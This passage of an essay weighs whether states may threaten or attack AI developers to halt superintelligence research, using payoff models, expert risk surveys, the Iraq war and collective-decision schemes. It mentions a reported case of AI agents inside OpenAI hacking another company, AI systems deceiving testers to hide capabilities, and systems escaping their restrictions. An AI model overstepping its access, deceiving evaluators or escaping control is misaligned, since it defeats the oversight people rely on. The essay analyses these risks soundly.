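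Their claim that a rival would gain from limits is also open to doubt. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained on Western models' outputs. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it restricted computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. But if the United States halted completely, China would presumably catch up within a year or so unless it stopped too.

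### What the Trump administration has said

In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down, President Trump said the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. Bessent thought laboratories should answer for what they build but also wanted the country to stay ahead, according to Reuters reports summarised in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026). On 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said the race would have no "second place". He said of cooperation with China, "Why would I want to do anything?", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

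The administration has since paid more attention to safety, but it has not changed its position on the speed of development. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, who said "We have to lead and lead responsibly" and announced a study of the risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments requires anyone to slow down. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), which covered the meeting, reported that Trump still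 did not share the fears and said nobody can put a brake on development.

Trump's question about China shows a weakness in his position. If a government sees no reason to negotiate while it is ahead, a worried rival may conclude that only pressure will get it to negotiate.

### Why yielding invites more threats

Suppose the United States accepted limits on AI because China had threatened its data centres. China might then try the same threat over tariffs or Taiwan, and other governments would have learned that such threats work. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort you, whereas a successful bargain gives nobody a reason to harm you.

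Threatening a Developer that is certain to refuse brings no profit. The threatener must either back down and look weak or spend resources on an attack that wins no concession. If it foresees this, it has no reason to make the threat. According to the same essay, however, carrying out a threat can make a threatener's later threats more credible, as it does for the mafia. A state that wanted to frighten several rivals might attack one that refused, as an example to the rest.

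### Extortion and self-protective warning

Refusal works only if the Objector would not attack for its own reasons. Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings applies here to force. *Extortion* is a threat made only to get a concession, while a *self-protective warning* is notice of an attack that the speaker would make anyway for its own safety. In the discussion of Samin's *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (2024), one reader gave the example of a lender who will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The lender would rather have the house than an unpaid loan, so an owner who refuses on principle will lose the house.

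In the numerical example, the Objector prefers fighting (−30) to full-speed research (−46.2), so it would attack even if it knew the Developer would never give in. A Developer that refused to bargain would get a war, worth −40 to it, instead of inspected research, worth 11.5. A reputation for firmness would not protect it, because the Objector would be attacking to stop the research, not to win a concession.

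If the Objector put the risk at 3% instead of 5%, full-speed research would be worth about −26 to it, and it would rather tolerate the research than fight. "Accept inspections or we strike" would then be extortion, and a Developer known for never yielding could safely ignore the threat. The Objector prefers fighting only if it puts the risk above about 3.4%, so an Objector that believes the risk is 3% has a motive to claim it is 5%.

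The Developer has to guess whether the Objector is bluffing. If it refuses inspections, it gets 14.9 if the Objector is bluffing and −40 if the Objector attacks. Accepting inspections gives it 11.5, so refusing is better only if the chance of an attack is below about 6%. If the Objector demands a complete halt, which is worth 0 to the Developer, refusing is better if that chance is below about 27%. These figures cover a single dispute, and a Developer that expects many more threats has some reason to refuse even when an attack is more likely than this.

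An Objector that is truly afraid can still attempt extortion. It prefers inspected research (−1.0) to fighting (−30), so once the Developer has let inspectors in, the Objector has no reason of its own to attack. If it still threatens to attack unless all research stops, it is trying to extort a further concession. The Developer's best policy may be to adopt inspections without waiting for a deal and refuse anything more. This depends on the Objector believing that inspections reduce the risk as much as the example assumes.

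A state can also disguise extortion as a warning by making it hard for itself to back down. Its president might promise voters a strike, or send an envoy with no authority to change the terms. Samin argues that the target should still refuse if the state made these arrangements to win a concession. Another reader replied that the Objector has as much reason to commit to attacking regardless of what the Developer does as the Developer has to commit to refusing, and that they will fight if both commit.

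### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

A party that always yields will attract unfair demands, but one that always refuses will lose deals that would have benefited it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looked for a policy in between. He imagines two players who each get 12 if they cooperate fully and 8 if they fail to cooperate. The first player insists on a deal that gives it 14 and the second player 9. He says the second player should refuse, although 9 is more than 8, because a player who accepts such deals will not be offered better ones.

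But the two players may honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky would let a player accept less than it thinks fair as long as the other player also gets less than it would from the fair deal. The player who thinks 12 each is fair could accept 10 if the other got 11. The other player would then have no reason to exaggerate its claims, because it would get 1 less than from the fair deal.

The version that Samin describes, which he takes from a later work of fiction by Yudkowsky, uses chance to the same end. Two parties have 10 units to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. You think 5 each is fair, but the other side offers you 4 and wants to keep 6. You accept with a probability just under 5/6. The other side can then expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have done better to offer you half. The same method works for worse offers:

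| Offer to you | Other side keeps | You accept with a probability just under | You can expect about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 (83%) | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5/7 (71%) | 2.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5/8 (63%) | 1.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 5/9 (56%) | 0.6 |

Someone who refused every unfair offer would get nothing in any of these cases. Under the policy, a party that honestly misjudges what you think is fair will usually still get a deal.

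The drawback is that some deals fail, and failure can be much worse than getting nothing. Samin's second example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be worth 2 to each, which Samin treats as the fair result. If one driver commits himself to going straight, the other should swerve about 97% of the time, and they crash in the other 3% of cases. The committed driver can then expect 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, a little less than he would get from the coin toss.

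### The risk of war

Suppose the Developer thinks inspected research is fair, while the Objector threatens war unless all research stops. The Objector gets 0 from a halt, −1.0 from inspected research and −30 from fighting. To make the demand unprofitable, the Developer has to refuse it slightly more often than 1 time in 30. If the Objector understands this, it should settle for inspections. If it makes the demand anyway, the chance of war is more than 3%, and over ten such disputes the chance of at least one war would be about 29%.

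The rule fails altogether if the Developer thinks it is entitled to full-speed research. To deter a threat, it would have to leave the Objector with less than the −46.2 the Objector gets from full-speed research. But the Objector gets −30 from the war even if the Developer refuses every time. No probability of refusal can make a threat unprofitable for a party that would rather fight than accept the present situation.

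Both versions of the rule also assume that the parties know a lot about each other. Yudkowsky's players can read each other's source code, and Samin had mainly AI systems in mind, but states can only guess at a rival's payoffs. Samin advises anyone who knows nothing about those payoffs not to give in at all, which could be disastrous if the threat is a sincere warning.

A leader would also have to go to war when chance required it, even though yielding would by then be better for her country. Kavka saw the same difficulty in the intention to retaliate after a nuclear attack. One of Samin's readers asked how anyone could follow such a policy openly without being accused of "gambling with lives". Others answered that governments needn't roll dice, because their rivals can't predict them perfectly anyway, but then nobody knows whether the chance of refusal is 3% or 30%.

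Negotiations between states also rarely end with one offer. If one state refuses an offer of 1 unit out of 10 and its rival can then offer 5, the rival loses little by trying the unfair offer first. Refusing to consider any later offer would prevent this, but it would also rule out a better proposal from a rival that had genuinely changed its mind.

Yudkowsky's original version may suit states better, because it can replace a small chance of war with a small but certain loss. The Developer could agree to a halt but withdraw a trade privilege worth more than 1.0 to the Objector. The Objector would then be worse off than under inspected research and would gain nothing by demanding more. Yudkowsky warns that such a penalty fails if the other side can get the same thing elsewhere, so the privilege would have to be one that only the Developer could supply. The Objector might also treat the penalty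 as a new provocation.

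## How much risk would justify coercion, and how well it must be shown

Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone will accept more force to stop it than someone who puts the chance at 1%. But even people who agree on the probability could disagree about how high it must be before an Objector may threaten force, and how good the evidence for it must be.

### Why exposing people to a risk can wrong them

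Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two members of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI companies have even less excuse than the driver, because they endanger eight billion people and have asked almost none of them.

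If the driver jumps without asking his passengers and lands safely, he has still wronged them by imposing the risk. They may therefore be entitled to stop him beforehand, and so may someone acting for them. An Objector that threatens a Developer can claim to be defending others in this way.

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be for imposing it to violate nobody's rights. If any chance were too much, nobody could drive. The limit could be lower for worse harms, but Nozick saw that a theory of rights gives no obvious way to set it. He thought society could ban some risky acts, though it might owe compensation to the people the ban restricts.

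The legal scholar George Fletcher suggested a more usable test in 1972. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, so none of them has a special complaint. A pilot exposes the people below to a danger that they do not impose on him, and Fletcher thought the pilot should pay if he crashes into their homes. By this test, a farmer in Kenya has a strong complaint against superintelligence research in California, much stronger than that of a government running a similar project.

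Asking everyone for consent would not work either. Häggström notes that if each person had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, but without vetoes some people would bear a risk they had refused. He asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would give Americans a say, but the Kenyan farmer would still have no vote.

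### Whether an honest belief in safety matters

Suppose a man points a gun at you and begins to pull the trigger, believing it is empty, but you know it is loaded. His mistake may mean that he deserves no punishment, but most people think you may still knock him down. Philosophers disagree about whether you may kill someone who threatens your life through no fault of their own. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that you may, and Michael Otsuka replied in 1994 that you may not. A Developer is easier to judge than these innocent threats because, like McMahan's careful driver, it chose to take the risk.

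How the Developer came to believe its work was safe also matters. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, thinks people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. A company that avoided outside review can hardly defend itself by saying nobody had shown it a problem.

But you know that the gun is loaded, while the Objector only believes that the research is dangerous. If the Objector is wrong, it will injure people who endangered nobody. The Developer's honest opinion is therefore some evidence about the risk, even if it is no defence. In the numerical example, if the Objector considered the Developer an equally good judge and averaged its own estimate of 5% with the Developer's 0.5%, it would arrive at 2.75% and no longer prefer to fight.

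### The thresholds in the numerical example

Let *p* be the chance that full-speed research ends in catastrophe. The Objector gains 4 if there is no catastrophe and loses 1,000 if there is one, so full-speed research is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 4 − 1,004*p*. Fighting is worth −30, so the Objector prefers it when *p* is above 34/1,004, the 3.4% mentioned earlier.

This sum ignores the Developer's losses. An outsider who counted both sides' gains and losses, using a single estimate of the risk, would value full-speed research at 24 − 2,024*p* and fighting at −70. Fighting is then less bad when *p* is above 94/2,024, or about 4.6%.

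The level of risk that would justify coercion depends most on how much each side would lose in a war. If each would lose 300, the Objector's threshold rises to 304/1,004, or about 30%.

| Whose gains and losses count | Full speed is worse than a halt above | Fighting is better than full speed above | The same if fighting costs each side 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objector's | 0.4% | 3.4% | 30% |
| Developer's | 2.0% | 5.9% | 31% |
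| Both | 1.2% | 4.6% | 31% |

At a risk between 0.4% and 3.4%, the Objector has reason to want the research stopped but not to fight over it. The Developer would stop voluntarily if it put the risk above 2%. With these numbers, then, the two would reach the point of war only if they disagreed about the risk. A Developer that expected much larger gains might continue even if it accepted the Objector's estimate.

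### What the sums leave out

The thresholds are based on comparing fighting only with full-speed research, although the Objector usually has options that are less harmful to it than fighting. Suppose it could impose sanctions that reduce its own payoff by 5, and fight later if they failed. At a 5% risk, inspected research is worth 29 more to it than fighting, so sanctions are worth trying first if they have more than about a 17% chance of securing inspections. This assumes the Objector can safely wait.

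These calculations also leave out everyone else. If the rest of the world would lose 5,000 in a catastrophe and gain nothing from the research, counting its losses lowers the threshold for both sides from 4.6% to 94/7,024, or 1.3%. But if the war would also inflict losses of 500 on bystanders, the threshold rises to 594/7,024, or 8.5%. An Objector that claims to act for the whole world has to count both kinds of loss.

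The biggest omission may be that fighting might not end the danger. A Developer can rebuild, and another company may take its place. If fighting only halved the chance of catastrophe, fighting would be worth −30 − 500*p* to the Objector, and the threshold would double to 34/504, or 6.7%. If nine tenths of the danger remained, the threshold would be about 33%. If the Developer rebuilt in secret and took less care, an attack might increase the danger, in which case no estimate of the risk could justify it. A delay is valuable if safety researchers can use the time, but the Objector has to explain why they would.

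### Tiny probabilities and the one percent doctrine

The threshold falls as the stakes rise. If the Objector would lose 1,000,000 in a catastrophe instead of 1,000, it would prefer to fight once the risk passed about 1 in 29,000. Counting future generations raises the stakes further. Häggström considers a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected death toll is 8,000 if only people now alive are counted, but 10 billion with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future people. With stakes this large, almost any suspicion could seem to justify a war, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

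Häggström doesn't rely on such calculations, because nobody has settled how to weigh a very small chance of a very large loss. A defender of coercion can likewise argue only from risks of several per cent, which people accept as serious in ordinary life. The calculations also don't always favour attack, since a war between nuclear powers might itself end humanity. If extinction outweighs everything else, the better course is the one that makes extinction less likely, which may be restraint.

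A cruder version has influenced a government. In November 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the United States had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response".

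Treating a 1% risk as a certainty is very different from multiplying the chance by the loss. At a 1% risk, full-speed research is worth about −6 to the Objector in the example, so it should not fight a war in which it would lose 30. If it treated the 1% as a certainty, it would value the research at −1,000 and accept a war in which it lost 900. Cheney's rule overstates the danger a hundredfold, which might be sensible for measures that do little harm, such as questioning the scientists, but not for war.

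### Surveys of the risk

Many published estimates for AI are well above 1%. The research group AI Impacts runs the largest regular survey. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues for AI research. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed the answers of 1,580. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%.

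The median estimate is therefore well above the 3.4% threshold, but at least a quarter of respondents gave estimates below it, and at least three quarters gave estimates below the 30% threshold for a more destructive war. If each respondent is equally likely to be right, the mean matters more than the median for this kind of calculation, and a minority with very high estimates raises the mean.

Campaigners sometimes overstate the results of the AI Impacts survey. Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median answer as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). But the survey question also covered permanent loss of power, which people might survive. It set no date and covered all future AI, whereas an Objector that attacks one project can remove only that project's share of the risk.

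In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress before 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The corresponding figures for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. An Objector could use the figures for rapid progress against a project that is likely to cause such progress, but by these experts' forecasts for 2030, there is probably time to try something other than war first.

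Whether a given chance of catastrophe justifies coercion depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 dangers and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. But the examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which would hardly justify a war.

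Experts disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe. In November, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk up to 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, others thought it low, and some said nobody knew enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton told the BBC in September that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

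Some critics of the surveys complain in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in these terms makes it seem more plausible. AI researchers' answers do depend on wording. In AI Impacts' survey, their median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. As Portfolio notes, the sample also probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to.

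Experts in building AI may not be experts in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least worried. Their lack of knowledge may explain why they worry less, but people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety.

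Repeating a number doesn't make it better evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the survey question. Their median answer was 10%, with far less spread than among human researchers. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. If so, an Objector that cited the models' answers as a second opinion would be counting the human estimates twice.

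Someone who distrusts all these figures still has to decide what to do. The Developer also relies on an estimate when it goes ahead, and has no better way to measure the risk. But a person can put the risk at 10% without supporting force, or even a slowdown. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% of respondents said faster AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% chose slower development.

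### When both sides are afraid

An Objector that claims a right to attack must expect its rival to claim the same right. Suppose China fears that American superintelligence will escape control, and the United States fears that China will use its own superintelligence to dominate the world. As Luban warned, a general permission to attack could then cover both. Each might have to defend itself against an attack that the other was entitled to make, so the principle could give them little guidance on how to avoid a war.

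Another idea of Nozick's might give an Objector that fears an accidental loss of control a stronger claim than one that fears domination. He suggested that others may forbid an act if it is dangerous in itself or if the person doing it is already planning a further wrong, but not just because that person might later decide to do wrong. American officials who fear domination are afraid of what Chinese leaders would later choose to do with superintelligence. Loss of control requires no further wrongful choice, since the system could cause a disaster while its makers were trying to prevent it.

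The distinction is easy to abuse, though, because a government that fears defeat can claim to fear an accident. Its conduct is better evidence of its motive. Its stated fear is more believable if it would accept the same limits and inspections it demands. If it keeps training large models, it imposes the same risk it complains of, and by Fletcher's test it has little standing.

The Objector also endangers people when it threatens war. Suppose a threat to bomb a data centre has a 2% chance of leading to a nuclear war. Most of the people at risk from that war never agreed to the threat, just as they never agreed to the research. The Objector can claim to be defending them only if its threat reduces the total danger they face.

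Saunders thinks nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, a standard that would apply to both sides. He suggests that the benefits should perhaps be ten times the costs, in case the calculation is wrong. In the example, the benefit of fighting is the expected loss avoided, 1,000*p*, and the cost is the 30 lost in the fight plus the expected gain given up. A tenfold margin raises the Objector's threshold from 3.4% to about 33%. Saunders thinks government sabotage might be better than a dangerous race if a Developer is behaving recklessly, but he would not support it today.

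### Iraq in 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. It had none of the stockpiles they expected. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to look for them, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991. The invasion and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 civilians.

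The official inquiries mostly concluded that the intelligence agencies had believed what they reported. A commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb told President Bush in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no sign that political pressure had changed those judgements, but it had no authority to examine how politicians had used them. A Senate report in 2008 concluded that some of the administration's public claims, especially about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, had gone beyond what the intelligence supported.

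One mistake concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, correctly thought the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets. Another mistake came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that he had made up. American analysts relied heavily on his reports although their own agencies had hardly any contact with him.

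The Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report described how these errors grew. Analysts assumed that Iraq had weapons, so they treated ambiguous evidence as confirmation and lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. They also built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying over the doubts. In Britain, Lord Butler's review found that the government's published dossier made claims at the outer limits of what the intelligence supported and left out warnings about how thin it was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had described the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", and that war had not been a last resort, because inspections could have continued.

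Those inspections had resumed in November 2002, and the inspectors found no stockpiles. But the Security Council had required Iraq to account for its old weapons, and Iraq could not do so fully, partly because it had destroyed many of them in secret. The American and British governments took this failure as evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons.

Inspectors could have settled the disagreement over Iraq within months because it was about what existed at the time, but nobody can find out what a future AI system will do by searching a building. That difficulty remains even though, as a defender of coercion can point out, the danger from AI is less hidden. AI developers announce their plans, and some of their own staff warn that the work could kill everyone, whereas Iraq's scientists were not warning the world about their weapons.

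Fear of a rival can mislead Developers too. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, because they thought Germany might build one first. Germany was not close to building one, and Saunders thinks the Allies could perhaps have learned this sooner. Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but most of his colleagues stayed.

### Waiting for clearer evidence

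The case of Iraq seems to favor waiting before using force. An Objector can answer that an AI system might look safe until it was too powerful to stop. If so, a rule that allows force only against an imminent attack, as many just war writers propose, would allow it too late to prevent the worst danger.

The example shows roughly when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the project is heading for catastrophe, and otherwise it is harmless. If the Objector waits and the project is harmless, its payoff is 4. If the project is dangerous, clear warning will come in time with probability *s*, and the Objector can then fight, with the usual payoff of −30. Without that warning, it loses 1,000. The expected payoff from waiting is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × (30*s* + 1,000(1 − *s*)), or −46.2 + 48.5*s*, and the payoff from attacking at once is −30. The Objector should therefore wait if *s*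 is more than about 33%. If it puts the risk at 10%, it should wait only if *s* is more than about 68%.

The speed of the last stage of AI development therefore matters as much as the danger. If that stage takes a year, an Objector with good intelligence can probably wait. If it takes days, as Abecassis thinks possible, early action looks better, though it is also more likely to hit a harmless project. Inspectors in the Developer's laboratories would increase *s*, and so would an agreed pause before each large training run. The Objector should seek these measures before it considers an attack, and a Developer that refuses them makes waiting more dangerous for everyone.

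### Standards of evidence

Most writers who propose a standard of evidence put the burden of proof on the Developer. Häggström thinks companies should convincingly show that the risk is small before releasing a system. The tens of thousands of people who signed a statement in late 2025 asked for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. Scher and colleagues compare AI development with the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. American regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year.

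The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept more risk. Häggström reports that Aaronson would let AI development continue if the chance of extinction were below 2%, because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new system separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have a less than even chance of surviving 35 of them.

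Saunders thinks even a 1 in 1,000 risk was probably too high for the first nuclear test in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculating that it almost certainly would not. He ranks the kinds of evidence of safety a developer might offer. A mathematical proof would be best, followed by a theory good enough to calculate the risk, but he expects neither for AI. Next comes a detailed safety argument, backed by tests, that most scientists accept, and then a long series of failed attempts to make the system do harm. He considers it unacceptable to patch one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, because the system may have many others.

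Tests alone can't establish safety. Häggström points out that testers can't try every situation a system will meet, and that a system able to deceive its testers could hide what it can do. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a passed one is of safety.

An Objector needs positive evidence of danger before it attacks a Developer, because an attack kills people and may start a war. A Developer's failure to prove its work safe is a good reason for a government to refuse a licence at home, or to withhold chips, but attacking on that basis would repeat the mistake over Iraq. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argued in 2002 that a state should have clear and convincing evidence before it uses force in self-defence. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General advised the Security Council to authorise force only against a "sufficiently clear and serious"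 threat, as a last resort, and only if it was likely to do more good than harm.

Courts can be demanding about such evidence. In 1988 an American frigate struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. Divers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and it rejected the American claim of self-defence.

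To meet a standard like that, an Objector would have to show that the Developer is running the project, that the system is likely to become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, that the safeguards will probably fail, and that an attack would reduce the danger. The first is the easiest to show, because the largest data centres are hard to hide. There is some evidence that the safeguards will probably fail. This summer about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked another company while trying to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times. That was a failure of control, but it doesn't show that a future failure would be fatal, or that bombing OpenAI's computers would prevent one elsewhere.

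The evidence would be stronger if a system repeatedly escaped its restrictions in tests that outsiders had reproduced, kept doing so after its makers tried to fix the cause, and could copy itself or improve its successors without human help. If the Developer knew this and still planned to train a more capable version, the case for force would be much stronger than any based on surveys. Most of this evidence would be inside the Developer's laboratory, and an Objector could seldom get it without the inspections it was asking for.

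## Who may judge the risk and act on it

Several governments may look at the same incomplete evidence and disagree about whether a project is dangerous. If each is allowed to attack on its own judgement, one mistaken government can start a war, however cautious the others are. The same problem arises for companies and private citizens, who have even less authority to use force.

### Why the most alarmed party decides

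Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group of well-meaning parties, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each party estimates how much good the step would do, with some random error. If anyone can act alone, the party with the highest estimate decides for the whole group, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overrated the goods.

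If each of *N* parties has an independent chance *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose a research project is harmless, five states could attack it, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm. Even if none of them is selfish or reckless, the chance that at least one attacks by mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten states, it is 65%.

The calculation assumes that the states make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same false report, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall to 10%, but their agreement would be no better evidence than one state's opinion.

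The curse applies to Developers too. If five companies could each build a dangerous system, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there would be a 41% chance that someone built it. Both sides therefore have an argument for a shared decision. An Objector can argue that somebody must be able to overrule the most optimistic Developer, and a Developer can argue that no frightened state should have that power alone.

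Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways for parties to judge whether to act, two of which rely on improving their estimates of the action's value. The parties can pool their evidence and reasoning, although states keep much of their evidence secret and may still disagree after sharing it. Each party can also correct its own estimate by asking what it should believe given that everyone else has considered the question and declined to act. In their model, a party that alone can act should do so whenever its estimate is above zero. If four parties could act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 1, the size of a typical error.

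Finally, the parties can leave the decision to the group, even if they privately think the group is wrong. They can follow existing law or hold a vote. If a vote is impossible, each can follow the result it would expect from one. Bostrom and colleagues cite the American biologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety guidelines the next year.

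They leave open who should vote. A vote among countries able to build superintelligence would exclude nearly everyone at risk. It would also exclude countries that could have developed the ability but chose not to because they thought it too dangerous. But a state that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote that binds the others.

### The cost of waiting for agreement

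If the danger is real, a state that waits for others to agree may act too late. Suppose each of the five states has an 80% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of raising an alarm when there is no danger. The table shows the chance of each kind of mistake under different rules.

| States that must agree before an attack | Chance of attacking a harmless project | Chance of failing to attack a dangerous one |
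|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

In the earlier numerical example, the Objector loses 34 by attacking a harmless project and 970 by failing to attack a dangerous one. If the project has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the average loss from mistakes is about 13 when any one of the five states can act alone. It falls to about 3 when two or three must agree, and rises to about 33 when all five must. Requiring a second state to agree therefore reduces the loss considerably, but requiring unanimity is worse than letting any state act alone.

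If the harm from the catastrophe were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the best rule would let a single state attack, so someone who expects extinction has some reason to reject the principle of conformity. But that result assumes that an attack ends the danger and that a mistaken one does only 34 in harm. If a mistaken attack could start a nuclear war, the case for a second opinion would be much stronger.

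Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that people who acted alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than failures such as Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague of them. Ellsberg's example also gives little support to an attack on a data centre, because his readers could examine the documents and decide what to do about the war, while an attacker decides for everyone.

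### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose an institution that could authorise preventive force without leaving the decision to one state that feels threatened. A state wanting to attack would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to have an impartial body review its conduct afterwards.

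The reviewers would ask whether the state had told the truth and used proportionate force. If they ruled against the state, it would face sanctions. States that had opposed the attack would also have to answer for their claims, and could face sanctions if the reviewers found that the attacking state had been right. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own procedures for checking the evidence before an attack and the state's conduct after it.

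A powerful state might promise to pay compensation and then refuse. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it could deposit the money in advance, as the United States and Iran did in the agreements that ended the hostage crisis in 1981. In the numerical example, the Objector prefers fighting to full-speed research by 16.2. Suppose it had to deposit 100 and would lose the deposit if the reviewers found against it. It would still attack if it saw a 10% chance of losing the review, because its expected loss would be only 10, but it would hold back if it saw a 50% chance, because its expected loss would be 50.

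A deposit therefore discourages a state that doubts its own evidence, but not one that is confident but wrong, as American intelligence agencies were about Iraq. It also favours rich states, unless its size depends on what each state can afford.

A state has some financial reason to seek Security Council approval for a war. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved. When Buchanan and Keohane wrote, the United States was paying more than 80% of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Council had not approved.

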